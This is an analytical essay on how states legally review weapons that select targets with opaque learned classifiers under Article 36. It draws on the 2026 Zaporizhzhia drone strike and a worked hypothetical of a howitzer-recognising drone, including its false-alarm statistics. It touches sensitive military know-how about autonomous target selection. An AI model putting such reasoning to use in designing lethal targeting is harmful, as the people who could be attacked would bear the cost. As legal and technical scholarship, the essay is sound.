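# Legal review of weapons that recognise targets with opaque learned classifiers

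## What is a weapons review, and what changes when the weapon has learned to recognise its targets?

A weapons review is a state's legal assessment of a new weapon before its forces use it. The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The reviewer is usually a lawyer in the defence ministry or the armed forces, who can consult engineers, doctors and other specialists. After looking at how the weapon works and how the forces expect to use it, the reviewer decides whether international law forbids that use always, sometimes or never.

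Most weapons strike what a person aims them at. Some newer ones carry software that picks out targets in camera images, using rules it learned from thousands of examples rather than rules an engineer wrote. The reviewer then has to decide whether the weapon can lawfully find its own targets, even though nobody can tell from reading the software what it responds to.

### Article 36 and the states it binds

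Article 36 applies whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare". The state has "to determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other rule of international law that applies to it. A "means" of warfare is equipment, other than a weapon, that adds directly to a force's offensive power. A "method" is the way forces use weapons or such equipment.

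The article doesn't set out a procedure for the review. In 2006 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, published a guide to conducting one. The ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, a page of its online casebook, reproduces much of the guide. The guide is not binding, though government experts from ten countries commented on drafts. According to the guide, the reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review and cannot rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another government. A weapon needs a new review if it is modified or if new evidence emerges about its performance.

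That last rule is hard to apply to software, because retraining can change every number in a drone's recognition software without changing how the drone looks. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, would require a fresh review only after a material change, whereas Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Under either approach, someone has to decide whether the retrained weapon is still the one the reviewer approved.

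More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not, but according to Buchan they are the only non-parties known to carry out reviews. The US Department of Defense requires reviews as a matter of policy, and its Directive 3000.09, as summarised by Outlook India (2026), adds review requirements for autonomous systems that could cause unintended engagements. But the US government has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", the unwritten rules that bind all states because states follow them out of a sense of legal obligation. Israel praises reviews as the best way to ensure that a state fights only with lawful weapons, but does not concede that states have a duty to conduct them.

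The ICRC thinks the duty to review weapons arguably applies to every state, because no state may use illegal weapons and a state cannot honour that obligation without checking what it acquires. Buchan accepts a narrower duty. He reads the Geneva Conventions' obligation to "ensure respect" for the laws of war as requiring a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Unlike Article 36, this duty would not require a review during study and development, and it would not cover rules outside the laws of war.

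This disagreement may make little practical difference, because so few parties seem to meet the duty they have plainly accepted. Buchan cites a 2019 count in which fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. Those countries generally keep the results secret, so outsiders have little evidence of how reviewers treat learned software.

### The criteria, and where recognition comes in

Under the ICRC's guide, the reviewer first checks whether a treaty or customary rule prohibits the particular weapon, as with poison, chemical and biological weapons, and lasers designed to blind. No such treaty yet covers weapons that select their own targets. States will discuss the matter again in Geneva in November 2026. If no specific prohibition applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules. One forbids weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and mostly concerns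 the wounds a weapon inflicts. Another forbids means and methods of warfare that may cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. A third forbids indiscriminate weapons, those that forces cannot aim at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires.

The last rule to consider is the Martens clause, which first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". The ICRC holds that a weapon can fail the review on this ground alone. Other lawyers disagree and read the clause as a reminder that customary law still applies where no treaty does.

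Target recognition matters to a weapons review because of the rule against indiscriminate weapons. That rule rests on the principle of distinction, under which forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. With a laser-guided bomb, a pilot or an observer on the ground makes that distinction. The reviewer checks the munition, for instance how far from the aim point it tends to land and how often the fuze fails. The ICRC's guide tells reviewers to examine "the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism", and its examples (failure rates, the sensitivity of unexploded ordnance) suit this kind of weapon.

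When a weapon selects its own target, its accuracy depends on both recognising the target correctly and hitting it. A drone may fly precisely into the vehicle its software picked, but that vehicle may be a school bus. The reviewer therefore has to examine how well the software tells objects apart, as well as how well the airframe reaches them. The Netherlands and Switzerland have accepted the first step of this reasoning for simpler equipment. Their joint paper, which Buchan quotes, holds that a review of a missile system must cover a targeting sensor installed as part of it. Buchan applies the same test to software, treating it as part of the weapon if it is integral to the attack.

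The doctoral thesis *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control* (Hughes, 2020) explains why this strains the older division of labour. Hughes argues that autonomous weapons act as both weapons and fighters, so rules written for soldiers have to be applied to the machine through the people who control it. Hughes sorts those people into four layers. Political leaders decide whether to fight with such systems, reviewers approve them for particular situations, developers determine how they recognise targets and civilians, and commanders decide how to use them in an attack. Reviewers who approve such a weapon are therefore also approving the recognition ability that developers built into it.

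In a separate chapter on deep learning, the technique behind most current image recognition, Hughes doubts that reviewers can do this job properly. He says it is nearly impossible to understand how the resulting algorithms reach decisions, and warns that a system can appear to work as intended when it does not.

### The strike at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times later reported that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators had concluded that no person chose the drone's final target. Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile, lists their reasons in its summary, *NYT* (2026). According to the investigators' reconstruction, operators sent the drone towards the station, where onboard software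 was to choose the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise.

Some of this is well established. The three people are dead, and reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed a small Nvidia computer, a Jetson Orin, inside each. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed the pictures showed its product.

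Other parts rest on statements by Ukrainian officials, who said that the drone flew in a group of about six, that none of the six transmitted radio signals, and that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. These details alone would settle little because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without an antenna could be flying a preprogrammed route. The better evidence is an unencrypted computer module. Experts who read it said that it held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

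Accounts differ on which drone that module came from. Meduza says it came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says investigators examined modules from both this attack and intact test drones, while The Insider mentions Nvidia computers only in the wreckage of other drones. The Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, and Russia has not publicly confirmed any of this.

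The drone's choice of the propane tanks is inferred from its training categories and flight path. It never reached them. According to Tom's Hardware, it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and blew up near people sheltering below. On the published facts, the deaths look more like the result of a navigation failure, and they are not evidence that the software mistook one object for another.

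The findings support fairly well the claim that somebody designed this type of drone to select its own aim point. Analysts had reached the same conclusion about an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, on similar grounds. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites the V2U's missing communication parts, its computing power and its behaviour in flight. Kateryna Bondar, also of CSIS, described the July strike as the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. As reported in Rzeczpospolita, that judgement is conditional on the findings holding up, and the condition seems right.

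Even if the software had recognised the propane tanks correctly and the drone had flown into them, the attack could still have been unlawful, because a propane tank at a petrol station is ordinarily a civilian object. A classifier sorts things by how they look to a sensor. People answer the legal question of whether a category of things is a military objective when they decide what to train the classifier on and where to send the weapon.

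### How a learned classifier works

The two questions are easier to separate for a simpler weapon, such as a hypothetical drone that recognises one type of self-propelled howitzer (a heavy gun on a tracked chassis) and attacks any it finds within an area that a commander has assigned. An enemy howitzer in service is a military objective by its nature, so the only doubt is whether the drone will recognise one correctly.

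The drone carries a learned classifier, a program that assigns sensor data to categories by rules it acquired from examples. The developers collect many pictures, and people label each one "howitzer" or "not howitzer". The computer treats a picture as a list of numbers. A small black-and-white image of 200 by 200 points is a list of 40,000 brightness values. The program multiplies these values by adjustable numbers, called parameters, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple function (a common one replaces every negative sum with zero). The results go into a second layer of the same kind, then a third, and so on. A typical image classifier has millions of parameters. The last layer produces a single number z, which the formula s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts into a confidence score between 0 and 1.

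The parameters start out random, so the scores are useless at first. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a penalty, which is −ln(s) for a picture of a howitzer with score s and −ln(1 − s) for any other picture. The penalty for a howitzer is 0.11 if it scores 0.9 and 2.30 if it scores 0.1. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would reduce the penalty. The training program makes all these changes, then repeats the process with the next batch of pictures, going through the whole collection many times.

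Nobody tells the program what a gun barrel is. It keeps whatever patterns reduce the penalty on the training pictures, which may include the mud that howitzers tend to stand in.

The developers also set a decision threshold, say 0.8, and the drone treats an object as a howitzer only if its score exceeds that value. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, in which the classifier labels something as a target that is not one, but it also means more howitzers are missed. Lowering it does the reverse. The formula does not guarantee that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the object is a howitzer. That reading is safe only if somebody has compared the scores with what the objects actually were, in conditions like those of the planned attack.

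Weapons that select targets by rule are much older than those that use learned classifiers. A missile that homes on enemy radars, for example, can compare the pulses it receives with a stored list of known transmitters. A similar seeker for the howitzer would use a template written by an engineer: a hull within certain dimensions, a long thin tube above it, and an engine of a certain heat in a certain place. Such a seeker may well make more mistakes than a learned classifier, which is largely why developers moved to learning. But a reviewer can work out its likely mistakes by reading the template and asking which civilian objects would fit it, such as a tracked crane.

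### What "opaque" means

A learned classifier is called opaque when people can read all its parameters and still cannot state the grounds for its decisions in terms that a person could check. Anyone with access to the howitzer classifier can print out every parameter and, with enough patience, work through the arithmetic behind any decision by hand. As long as the parameters stay fixed, the same picture gets the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. But one parameter among millions, with a value of −0.0137, means nothing by itself, and no line of the printout corresponds to "barrel" or "tracks".

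Secrecy is a separate problem from opacity. If a contractor withholds the code, the buyer can demand it, but having the code will not make the classifier less opaque. Buchan lists continued learning as a separate difficulty for reviewers, since a system that goes on learning in service may acquire behaviour that nobody tested. The howitzer drone does not keep learning, because its developers froze its parameters before submitting it for review.

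According to the experts, the module from Ukraine was unencrypted and its target categories were readable, which made it about as open as a captured weapon could be. But a category is only the name of an output. An investigator who knows that a drone has learned the category "propane tank" cannot tell from that which water tanks, boilers or grain silos would also score above the threshold.

Buchan sees a legal problem even when tests show that a weapon has an excellent record of telling combatants from civilians, because without a sound technical explanation of that record, "such compliance may be more luck than judgement".

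### The howitzer drone's test results

Before the review, the developers run the classifier on 2,000 pictures they kept out of training. Half show the howitzer and half show civilian vehicles.

| The picture shows | Classifier's output: howitzer | Classifier's output: not howitzer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howitzer | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Civilian vehicle | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

The classifier recognises 98% of the 1,000 howitzers and mistakes 0.5% of the 1,000 civilian vehicles for howitzers. Combining these results into a single accuracy figure of 98.75% would hide the difference between the two kinds of mistake. When the classifier misses a howitzer, the drone fails to attack a military target. Each of the five false alarms is a civilian vehicle that the drone would have attacked, probably with people inside. These figures would all change with a different threshold or a different collection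 of pictures.

The reviewer receives these counts and the full list of parameters. Under the ICRC's guide, the reviewer could also order any further test the review needs.

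## How certain must the reviewer be, and of what?

In tests, the howitzer drone misclassified 5 of 1,000 civilian vehicles as howitzers. To decide whether that is too many, the reviewer needs to know how much certainty the law requires, and about which facts. Neither the treaty nor the ICRC's guide sets a numerical threshold.

### The nearest thing to a standard

Article 36 obliges a state "to determine" whether use of the weapon would be unlawful. The verb implies that the state must reach a conclusion, but the article does not specify how certain the reviewer must be. It does not say whether the balance of probabilities is enough, as it may be in a civil court, or whether the reviewer must have no reasonable doubt, as a criminal court must to convict.

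In 1987 the ICRC published Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann's *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*. It is a scholarly work and does not bind states, but most of its authors had attended the conference that negotiated the Protocol. Two of its passages come close to a standard, though neither gives a figure. One gives the example of a weapon that is unlawful in itself because it is "so imprecise that it would inevitably cause indiscriminate damage". The other limits the review to the weapon's "normal or expected use".

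The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006) sets no error rate for the targeting mechanism. Its nearest wording to a standard is that the reviewer judges whether the weapon is "capable of being used lawfully in certain foreseeable situations and under certain conditions". A footnote on the natural environment quotes a rule from the ICRC's study of customary law, under which "lack of scientific certainty" about environmental effects does not excuse a force from taking feasible precautions. The rule leaves open how much uncertainty about those effects is acceptable.

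The ICRC once proposed figures for a different rule, the one against unnecessary suffering. McClelland (2003), then the British Army lawyer who reviewed land equipment, describes the proposal and the response to it in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*. Under the ICRC's SIrUS Project, a weapon would have broken the rule if, among other criteria, its design led to the deaths of more than 25% of its victims in the field or more than 5% in hospital. Government experts who met in Switzerland in 2001 objected that the criteria left out military necessity, which reviewers have to weigh against the injuries.

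That objection is weaker against a limit on false alarms. Distinction involves no such weighing, because no military advantage entitles a force to aim at a civilian vehicle. A numerical limit for recognition software would therefore be easier to defend in principle than the SIrUS figures were, though somebody would still have to justify the number.

### Normal use and best efforts

According to a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, the commentary's test covers "the normal use of a weapon as foreseen at the time of the evaluation". "Normal" means how the forces plan to use the weapon. If they plan to send the howitzer drone over farmland in summer, the reviewer must consider tractors, grain lorries and combine harvesters. If they also plan to use it at the edges of towns, town traffic is part of normal use, even if the developers tested the drone only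 over fields.

The phrase "as foreseen at the time" protects the reviewer from being judged in hindsight. If the drone later attacks a type of crane that nobody could have expected in the area, that alone does not make the review defective. Taken literally, though, the phrase would also benefit lazy reviewers, because they would be answerable only for what they had foreseen.

The EJIL: Talk! post treats the review as a duty of due diligence, which a state can fulfil even if the result turns out badly. States have wide discretion over how they conduct reviews, but they must make their best efforts to reach a proper legal determination. A state that falls short is studying or developing the weapon in breach of international law. The post identifies four such failures: holding no review, skipping a relevant stage of development, ignoring relevant and available data about the weapon's foreseen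 use, and ignoring rules that bind the state. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) similarly describes Article 36 as codifying the older duty to carry out legal obligations in good faith.

This reading is persuasive because Article 36 leaves the procedure open and no procedure could guarantee a correct answer. But a lot depends on what counts as "available". If the ministry never flew the drone over snow, it has no data about snow. Best efforts should include obtaining data that the ministry could readily get; otherwise a state could lighten its duty by testing less. The ICRC's guide supports this in other fields. Its questions about the environment include whether anybody has conducted and examined adequate scientific studies, and it applies the same point to medical evidence for weapons that injure in unfamiliar ways.

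The effort also grows as the weapon is developed. McClelland describes a process that runs from concept through assessment, demonstration and manufacture to service and disposal, with legal advice at each main decision. Early advice may rest on little more than a design, and the lawyer refines it as tests show what the equipment can do. A reviewer could reasonably approve trials of the howitzer drone on evidence far too weak to justify buying a thousand of them.

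However carefully a state reviews the drone, its care bears only on whether it met its duty under Article 36. Using the drone is still unlawful if it turns out that nobody can direct it at a military objective.

### Three propositions about the drone

A reviewer might have to establish any of three propositions, each of which requires different evidence. The propositions use two terms. The operating conditions are the places, seasons, sensor angles, target types and surrounding objects for which a state approves a weapon. A feature is a pattern in the input, such as an edge, a texture or a gun barrel, to which part of a classifier responds.

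| Proposition | Legal rule in Additional Protocol I | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The drone can be directed at a military objective at all | Article 51(4)(b), on weapons that forces cannot direct at a specific military objective | Statistical: trials in which it picks out howitzers |
| It will behave as foreseen in its operating conditions | Article 36, with the rules on limiting effects, proportionality and precautions in Articles 51 and 57 | Mainly statistical, from trials in those conditions; an explanation could help with untested ones |
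| The features it treats as marking a howitzer are lawful grounds for attack | Article 52(2), which defines military objectives, and the duty to verify targets in Article 57 | Explanatory: evidence of what the classifier responds to |

The existing test results are strong evidence that the drone can be directed at a military objective, since a weapon striking at random could not have produced them. The reviewer does not need to know how the drone produced these results. The developers would still have to show that the airframe hits the targets the classifier selects.

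Showing that the drone will behave as foreseen is harder, because the claim covers every place and season listed in the approval. Trials can support the claim if they resemble those conditions. An explanation of how the classifier recognises targets would help with conditions the trials did not cover. For example, if the reviewer knew that the classifier relied on the shape of the barrel, they would have some reason to expect it to keep working when the fields change colour.

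The proposition about lawful grounds differs in kind, because a high test score cannot establish it. A classifier that responds to the mud around a vehicle could do very well in trials where every howitzer stands in mud and every civilian vehicle stands on a road, but mud does not make an object a military objective. Under Article 52(2), an object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage.

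An explanation can also count against a weapon. *New capabilities in warfare* (Backstrom and Henderson, 2013) gives the example of victim-triggered landmines, which cannot distinguish civilians from combatants in places that civilians frequent. We know that a pressure-operated mine responds to weight, and that explains why it cannot make the distinction. The article also separates attacks on a named individual from "signature" strikes, which target people for behaviour such as unloading explosives or gathering at certain places. Even if software recognised a gathering without error, a lawyer would still have to decide whether gathering there was a ground for attack.

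This proposition has the least support in the treaty of the three. Article 52(2) defines what forces may attack, but not how they must recognise it. Article 57 supports the proposition better, because it requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Checking for mud hardly counts as verification. A defender of the drone could answer that soldiers routinely rely on indirect signs, and that a sign is good enough if it proves dependable in realistic trials. Whether the law requires an explanation when the test results are good is therefore a separate and harder question.

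### How much must the weapon's behaviour be predictable?

Under a lenient reading of the rule against indiscriminate weapons, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if nobody could ever use it lawfully. Under a stricter reading, the reviewer must be able to foresee the weapon's effects, so the weapon must be predictable and reliable. A weapon is predictable if people can say in advance how it will behave in given conditions, including how often it will go wrong. It is reliable if it does its job consistently. An old mortar may scatter its shells over a hundred metres and still be predictable, because its crew knows the size of the scatter.

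The wording supports the low reading. The treaty prohibits weapons that "cannot be directed" at a specific military objective, and the commentary's example is a weapon that would "inevitably" cause indiscriminate damage. A much stricter rule might prohibit ordinary artillery, which armies fire lawfully at targets in open country. The low reading also divides the work sensibly. The reviewer rejects weapons that have no lawful use, and the commander, who knows the time and place of each attack, applies the remaining rules to it. McClelland's account fits this division. He excludes rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire, from the review because they belong to particular operations and the reviewer cannot anticipate them.

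The howitzer drone passes this test easily, because there are surely stretches of empty steppe where any self-propelled gun belongs to the enemy and no civilian vehicle is in range. But the low reading sets almost no standard for the recognition software, so a drone with a very poor classifier would pass too. Even if its classifier labelled 500 of 1,000 civilian vehicles as howitzers, the drone would have at least one lawful use, since there would be no civilian vehicles to mislabel on the empty steppe.

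The case for the demanding reading starts from the words "in some or all circumstances" in Article 36. Finding one lawful use shows only that the drone is not unlawful in all circumstances. The reviewer still has to work out where its use would be unlawful, which requires some idea of how it behaves in those circumstances. The case also draws on the proportionality rule, which forbids attacks that "may be expected to cause" civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. Nobody can form a sensible expectation about a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict.

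The division of work between reviewer and commander also differs for this weapon, because the commander who launches it may never see the vehicle it attacks. If the reviewer has not established how well the drone recognises targets, the commander cannot find out at the time of the attack.

The Protocol, however, does not make predictability and reliability conditions that every weapon must meet. Both sides could cite a sentence in the ICRC's guide that makes the rules commanders apply in the field relevant to the review "to the extent that" the weapon's characteristics, expected use and foreseeable effects allow the reviewer to judge compliance. It makes more sense to withhold approval for conditions in which nobody can foresee the effects than to read this sentence as letting reviewers leave aside whatever they cannot foresee. For a learned classifier, that reading would have the perverse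 result that the less its developers understood, the less the reviewer would have to decide.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) repeats the organisation's call for new, legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 the ICRC has wanted those rules to include a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The proposal suggests that not all states regard the demanding reading as settled law, although a new treaty can also spell out an existing duty.

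The demanding reading would not lead to a ban on the howitzer drone. The reviewer has some basis for predicting about 5 false alarms per 1,000 civilian vehicles over summer farmland with traffic like that in the test pictures, but no comparable basis for predicting the rate over snow or a building site full of tracked cranes. The low reading is probably right about which weapons are indiscriminate by nature. But Article 36 requires more than that classification, and the demanding reading is the better guide for the rest of the reviewer's job.

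### The presumption of civilian status

Two further rules deal with doubt during an attack. Under Article 50(1), forces must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is contributing to military action, forces must presume that it is not. So if an observer recognises a farm lorry but is unsure whether it carries shells, forces must not attack it. If the observer cannot tell whether the object is a lorry or a howitzer, the duty to verify the target is more directly relevant.

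States and courts have described in words how much doubt is permissible. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the information. Backstrom and Henderson cite the 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. The trial chamber held that forces may not attack a normally civilian object when "it is not reasonable to believe" that it is contributing to military action. The test depends on the circumstances of the person considering the attack and the information available to them. Backstrom and Henderson also cite the rules-of-engagement card that coalition land forces carried in Iraq, which required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. All these standards concern the belief of the person deciding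 whether to attack.

The howitzer drone instead has a decision threshold and ignores every object that scores below 0.8. A low score is only a rough substitute for doubt, although the drone's developers might claim that the threshold makes it hold its fire when in doubt. If none of the training pictures showed a tracked crane, nothing in the training ensured that a crane would score low. The classifier might give a crane 0.95, even though a person who had never seen one would probably hesitate.

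The threshold also takes no account of how common howitzers are in the area. In the test, half the pictures showed howitzers, and 980 of the 985 objects that scored above the threshold really were howitzers, or 99.5%. Now suppose the drone searches an area with 2 howitzers and 400 civilian vehicles, and makes mistakes at the same rates as before:

- Howitzers above the threshold: 2 × 0.98 = 1.96
- Civilian vehicles above the threshold: 400 × 0.005 = 2

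About half the objects the drone selected would be civilian vehicles. A commander who knew this could hardly be reasonably certain about any one object, even though each would have cleared the threshold that worked well in the test.

Even when the classifier recognises an object correctly, there may be doubt about whether attacking it would be lawful. A howitzer of the right type may be standing in a museum courtyard, or its crew may be trying to surrender. The classifier's score measures how closely the object resembles the howitzers in the training data, so these facts may not affect it at all.

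A threshold can still be part of a lawful design if the developers have checked the scores in the operating conditions and somebody with legal responsibility has decided how much doubt is acceptable. Choosing 0.8 partly decides how much doubt is acceptable, even if an engineer chose it only to improve the test results. The weapon also needs a set response to doubtful objects. Backstrom and Henderson describe a targeting system that alerts another sensor or a human operator and is programmed not to release the weapon by itself. For a drone without a radio link, the only cautious option may be to fly on without attacking.

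### Are human errors a fair comparison?

People make mistakes too, and a tired gun crew might raise more than 5 false alarms in 1,000. If the drone would hit fewer civilians than soldiers doing the same job, refusing to approve it could lead to more deaths. Comparing the drone with soldiers also fits Hughes's view that autonomous weapons act as fighters as well as weapons.

Under a test like the one in the Galić judgment, a court judges each attack by what it was reasonable to believe at the time, so soldiers have no lawful quota of mistakes. A soldier who fires recklessly at his 200th target is not excused by having identified the first 199 correctly, though one who makes several mistakes may break no rule if each was reasonable. A human error rate counts reckless and reasonable errors alike. If a reviewer adopted it as the drone's pass mark, the drone would be allowed more errors because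 people sometimes attack unlawfully.

The comparison is also hard to make fairly. The reviewer could show the same 2,000 pictures to trained observers and count their mistakes. Suppose they mislabel 8 civilian vehicles and the drone mislabels 5. In the field, an observer can often look again, radio a colleague or wait for the vehicle to turn, but the picture test allows none of these. Also, if every drone carries the same parameters and one mislabels a crane, the rest are likely to mislabel it from the same angle, whereas thirty observers are less likely to all make the same mistake.

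Human performance is more useful as evidence of what precautions are feasible. Suppose an operator watching the drone's camera would have caught four of its five false alarms, and the forces could have fitted a working video link. The reviewer would have good reason to ask why the drone should attack without that check. The case for adding an operator would be weaker if the operator would have caught none of the false alarms, or would have overruled the drone when it was right.

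### What to ask the engineers about reliability

Backstrom, an engineer, and Henderson, who wrote a treatise on targeting law, argue that lawyers cannot review complex weapons on their own. Lawyers need to know how the forces will use the weapon so that they can turn its technical problems into practical instructions for its operators. Developers need to know the legal principles that govern its use. Secrecy often makes it hard to share this knowledge, because details of a weapon's capability may be highly classified and split among people who are not free to disclose them. Lawyers, engineers and operators therefore have to find ways to cooperate within these restrictions. A reviewer who receives only a summary figure for reliability should find out who has seen the data behind it.

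The reviewer can ask how distinctive the intended targets are. Backstrom and Henderson discuss a Lockheed Martin design for an autonomous munition that could detect a T-72 tank, ignore it as a low priority and continue searching for an SA-8 missile launcher. They presume that such high-priority targets are clearly military, which makes it easier to program software to identify them. It would still be difficult to program software to identify ambulances that the enemy was misusing as command vehicles. For the howitzer drone, the reviewer would want a list of civilian machines with tracks and a long boom, and the number of each in the test collection.

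The origin of the test data matters even more. Backstrom and Henderson cite a 2008 report by two advisory boards to the US government, which found that automatic target recognition had worked in the laboratory but had not proved reliable in the field. The report contrasted real data with "unrealistic controlled data for assessing the performance of algorithms". It predates the learned classifiers now in use, so it can't show how often they fail. It is still a good reason to ask engineers whether a weapon's reliability figure comes from data that somebody selected and tidied or from whatever its sensors met in the field. The howitzer drone's figure came from 2,000 pictures that its own developers had collected.

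## Why does a good test score leave the reviewer uncertain?

The howitzer drone raised 5 false alarms on 1,000 pictures of civilian vehicles. That figure would be uncertain even in a perfectly fair test, because 1,000 vehicles is a small sample. The larger source of doubt is that developers almost never have a fair sample of pictures from the places where the weapon will be used.

### What a score proves when the sampling is ideal

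Suppose the test had been ideal, with each picture drawn independently and at random from exactly the vehicles, places and weather that the drone will meet. Let p be the true false-alarm rate, the share of civilian vehicles under those conditions that the classifier would label as howitzers. The chance that it mislabels none of n civilian vehicles is then (1 − p)^n.

A perfect score does not prove that p is zero. It only makes high values of p implausible, because a classifier with a high error rate would probably have slipped at least once. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound:

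- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n

If a classifier makes no errors in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developers need about 30,000 trials without an error. The classifier is likely to pass that test only if its true error rate is well below the limit. At exactly 1 in 10,000, it would make three errors on average in 30,000 trials and would pass only 5% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it would pass about three times in four.

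The drone did make mistakes, so the calculation changes slightly. The bound is now the rate at which 5 or fewer errors in 1,000 trials would occur only 5% of the time, and that rate is about 1.05%. The 0.5% in the test report is therefore compatible with a true rate twice as high. (This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the drone's rate is below 1.05%. It means that someone who calculates bounds this way, test after test, will set them too low at most 5% of the time.)

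The formula does not specify what limit to aim for. In a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, the National Academies concluded that how much testing is enough depends as much on the people who will use a system as on its developers and testers. A reviewer would do well to get the limit from the armed forces before the trials begin, because one chosen afterwards is likely to be one the weapon has already met.

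Even this modest result depends on the trials being independent, and pictures often aren't. Developers may film one tractor from many sides, and a classifier that mistakes it once will probably mistake it again. Suppose the 1,000 pictures show only 50 vehicles. In the extreme case, where the classifier gives the same answer for every picture of a given vehicle, the developers have effectively run 50 trials, and a perfect score would put the upper bound at about 6%. The reviewer therefore needs to know how many vehicles were tested as well as how many pictures. The bound is also too low if the developers chose the threshold of 0.8 because it gave good results on these pictures.

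### From an error rate to the objects the drone selects

In the earlier example of an area with 2 howitzers and 400 civilian vehicles, about half of the objects the drone selected were civilian.

If an area holds H howitzers and C civilian vehicles, and the classifier recognises a fraction r of the howitzers and has a false-alarm rate f, the share of its selections that are howitzers is rH / (rH + fC). In the test, C and H were equal. In this area C is 200 times H, so with the same r and f there are 200 times as many false alarms for each correctly selected howitzer. The table keeps r at 98% and varies only f.

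| False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms among 400 civilian vehicles | Share of selections that are howitzers | Error-free trials needed to show a rate this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05% (upper bound from the test) | 4.2 | 32% | about 290 |
| 0.5% (observed in the test) | 2 | 49% | 600 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 83% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 98% | 30,000 |
| 0.005% | 0.02 | 99% | 60,000 |

If the forces want 99 of every 100 selected objects to be howitzers, the classifier needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 20,000. The developers need about 60,000 error-free trials to demonstrate that rate, but their test set has only 1,000 pictures of civilian vehicles.

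A commander can get much the same improvement with less effort by choosing a different area. If there are 2 howitzers and only 10 civilian vehicles, the existing classifier will select, on average, 1.96 howitzers and 0.05 civilian vehicles, and about 97% of its selections will be correct. So the same test result could justify approval for one area and refusal for another. The calculation also assumes the howitzers are still there. If they left during the night, every object the drone selects in the morning is a false alarm.

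### Shortcuts and the story of the tanks

This arithmetic assumed a random sample from the drone's future surroundings. In practice developers photograph what they can reach, often on a few days at a few sites. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, mostly from the French aerospace, rail and car industries, explain that data essentially determine what a learned component does, as instructions do for ordinary software. An accidental feature of the photographs can therefore affect what the weapon recognises as a target.

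This problem is usually a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training and test data but does not define the target. Developers commonly collect all their pictures first and then set some aside for testing. If the howitzers stood in mud when they were photographed, mud appears in both the training and test pictures, and a classifier can score well by recognising mud instead of howitzers.

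*Lecture Notes in Deep Learning*, from the German university FAU, gives an example in which researchers recorded 51 speakers on two microphones at once, one close to the mouth and the other on a video camera about two and a half metres away. A plot of the recordings by similarity showed two clear groups, one for each microphone, although the speakers and the words were the same. If a clinic recorded patients with a disease on one microphone and healthy people on the other, a network could appear to diagnose the disease by recognising the microphone.

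The most famous example of a classifier learning a shortcut is a story that probably never happened. In the usual version, army researchers trained a network on photographs of woods with and without hidden tanks. It correctly sorted all the photographs they had held back for testing, then failed on a new batch. Somebody noticed that all the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

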